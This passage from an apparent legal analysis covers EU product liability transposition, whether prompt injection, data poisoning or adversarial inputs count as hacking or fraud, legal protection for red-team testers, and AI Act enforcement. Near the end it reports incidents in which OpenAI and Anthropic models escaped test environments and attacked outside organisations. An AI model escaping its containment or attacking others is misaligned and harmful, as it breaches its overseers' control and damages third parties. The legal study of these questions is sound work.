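The directive would not help the mothers whom the CV tool marked down. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Discrimination and lost income from a missed job are not enough on their own. These applicants would have to use equal-treatment law, usually against the employer, or claim compensation under the GDPR if someone processed their data unlawfully. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate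 directive on AI liability that might have made fault easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Businesses cannot claim under the product directive, so the employers would depend on their contracts with the provider.

EU countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and many started late. Reed Smith's late-summer survey found the following.

| Status | Countries |
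|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

The German parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Some of the other countries may also have passed theirs since the survey. In a country that misses the deadline, a patient generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Courts there must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as they can, but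 that may not be enough for software to count as a product.

### Whether fooling a model is hacking

The AI Act puts nearly all its duties on the companies that build and use AI, so whether someone who manipulates an AI system has broken the law depends mostly on criminal law. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) examines this question under American law. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, was aimed at people who break into computers. It punishes access without authorisation, or beyond what someone is authorised to do. A person who puts stickers on a stop sign so that a driverless car reads it as a speed limit sign has changed what the car's camera records, but has not entered the car's computer.

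A prosecutor could also invoke the CFAA's ban on intentionally damaging a computer by transmitting information, since the Act defines damage to include impairing a system's integrity. The prosecutor could argue that the altered sign transmits such information through the camera. But on that reading, someone who wears make-up to confuse a shop's face-recognition system might commit a federal crime. Calo and colleagues warned that if the law did not adapt, it could leave some harmful manipulation unpunished, give companies too little reason to secure their models, and deter researchers from looking for weaknesses.

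Courts have since narrowed the access rule. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even if not for that purpose. The test is whether the part of the computer a person uses is open or closed to them. By that logic, someone who gets a public chatbot to write a fraudulent letter has not entered a closed part of the system, although she may have broken the terms of use. The answer is less clear if her prompt reveals another customer's data.

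Companies that sue over manipulation have tended to allege more than manipulative prompts. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it accused of using stolen customer keys to access its AI service and bypass its safeguards. In 2025, the medical AI company OpenEvidence accused a competitor, Pathway Medical, of extracting its hidden instructions through prompt injection, but also alleged that Pathway had used a doctor's identification number to gain access. Stolen keys and false identities fit the CFAA much more easily than prompts do, so such cases may never settle whether prompt injection alone is unauthorised access.

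European law has a similar gap. A 2013 EU directive requires countries to punish illegal access to information systems where the offender infringes a security measure. It is unclear whether a model's refusal training counts as a security measure. The directive also covers serious interference with a system or its data, which fits poisoning better than misleading inputs because poisoning changes stored data.

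Fraud law often works better than hacking law. Since 1986, it has been a crime in Germany to influence the result of data processing by using incorrect data in order to gain money at someone else's expense. Britain's Fraud Act 2006 covers false statements submitted to a machine. An applicant who obtains a loan with a forged bank statement could be guilty under either law, regardless of how the lender's model works. If the facts in her application are all true but it contains hidden text instructing the model to approve her, a prosecutor would have more to prove. Traffic law can deal with the road sign.

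The AI Act focuses on providers, but the 2026 ban on non-consensual AI-made intimate images also forbids deployers from bypassing a system's safeguards to make such images. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for private purposes, so national criminal law has to deal with them.

### Testers who act in good faith

An honest tester often does what an attacker does. She may open several accounts, send thousands of hostile prompts and keep the forbidden answers as evidence. A tester hired by the company has permission under her contract, but an independent researcher usually has no such protection and risks losing her account or being sued.

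*Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argued that a narrow reading of the CFAA would reduce researchers' legal risk. The Supreme Court adopted a narrow reading in 2021, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. That policy does not stop companies from suing. Because it concerns security flaws, it also may not protect someone who tests whether a hiring model discriminates.

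*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue researchers who follow accepted rules for disclosing flaws, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because monitoring software can wrongly flag testers as criminals. An independent party could approve researchers in advance, so that companies could not favour friendly ones. Advance approval would also largely address the risk of attackers posing as researchers, and a company could still block an approved tester who leaked private data or caused damage.

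A company's voluntary promise protects researchers only if the company keeps it, and lawmakers have been slow to offer stronger protection. In 2024, US copyright authorities rejected a request to exempt AI trustworthiness research from the ban on circumventing technical protection. In 2025, however, Portugal exempted good-faith security researchers from punishment under its cybercrime law if they report what they find promptly, do no unnecessary damage and seek no improper profit. The EU's network security rules encourage but do not require other member states to protect researchers.

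The 2026 amendments to the AI Act address the testing of whether image generators refuse to produce child sexual abuse material. This testing is especially risky because a company cannot show that its generator refuses unless somebody tries to make it produce such material, and producing it is a crime. The European Parliament and Council state that the new ban should not prevent red teaming to check compliance where national law recognises a defence for it. Testers therefore need to check that their country has such a defence before they start.

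### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order the provider to fix, restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a developer with turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

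The AI Office also supervises most AI systems built on their provider's own model, and those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. For these systems, the 2026 amendments let its inspectors enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. The office can make a company's promises binding instead of fining it. If a company ignores an order, the office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. National authorities supervise most other systems. Fines for small and mid-sized companies are capped at the fixed amount or the percentage, whichever is lower.

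The first public cases under these powers concern AI agents that attacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Anthropic disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. No outsider had manipulated the agents in either case, so the investigations concern a company's control of its own models, not resistance to jailbreaks, poisoning or prompt injection.

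Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or be delayed until January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, lists the Commission's questions, including how many incidents there had been, how they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment and security.

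*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research and testing before release, and the agents were being tested. However, Stanciuc reports the view that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This view has some merit, because a developer's duty to manage systemic risk would achieve little if it began only after the most dangerous tests were over. But the exemption's wording is broad, and a court may require the Commission to follow it.

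OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the company had to report it, but that the reporting duty may not cover similar incidents in the future.

Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check evaluation results and the amount of computing used. With the same capacity, the AI Office could repeat a developer's jailbreak tests without waiting for an incident.
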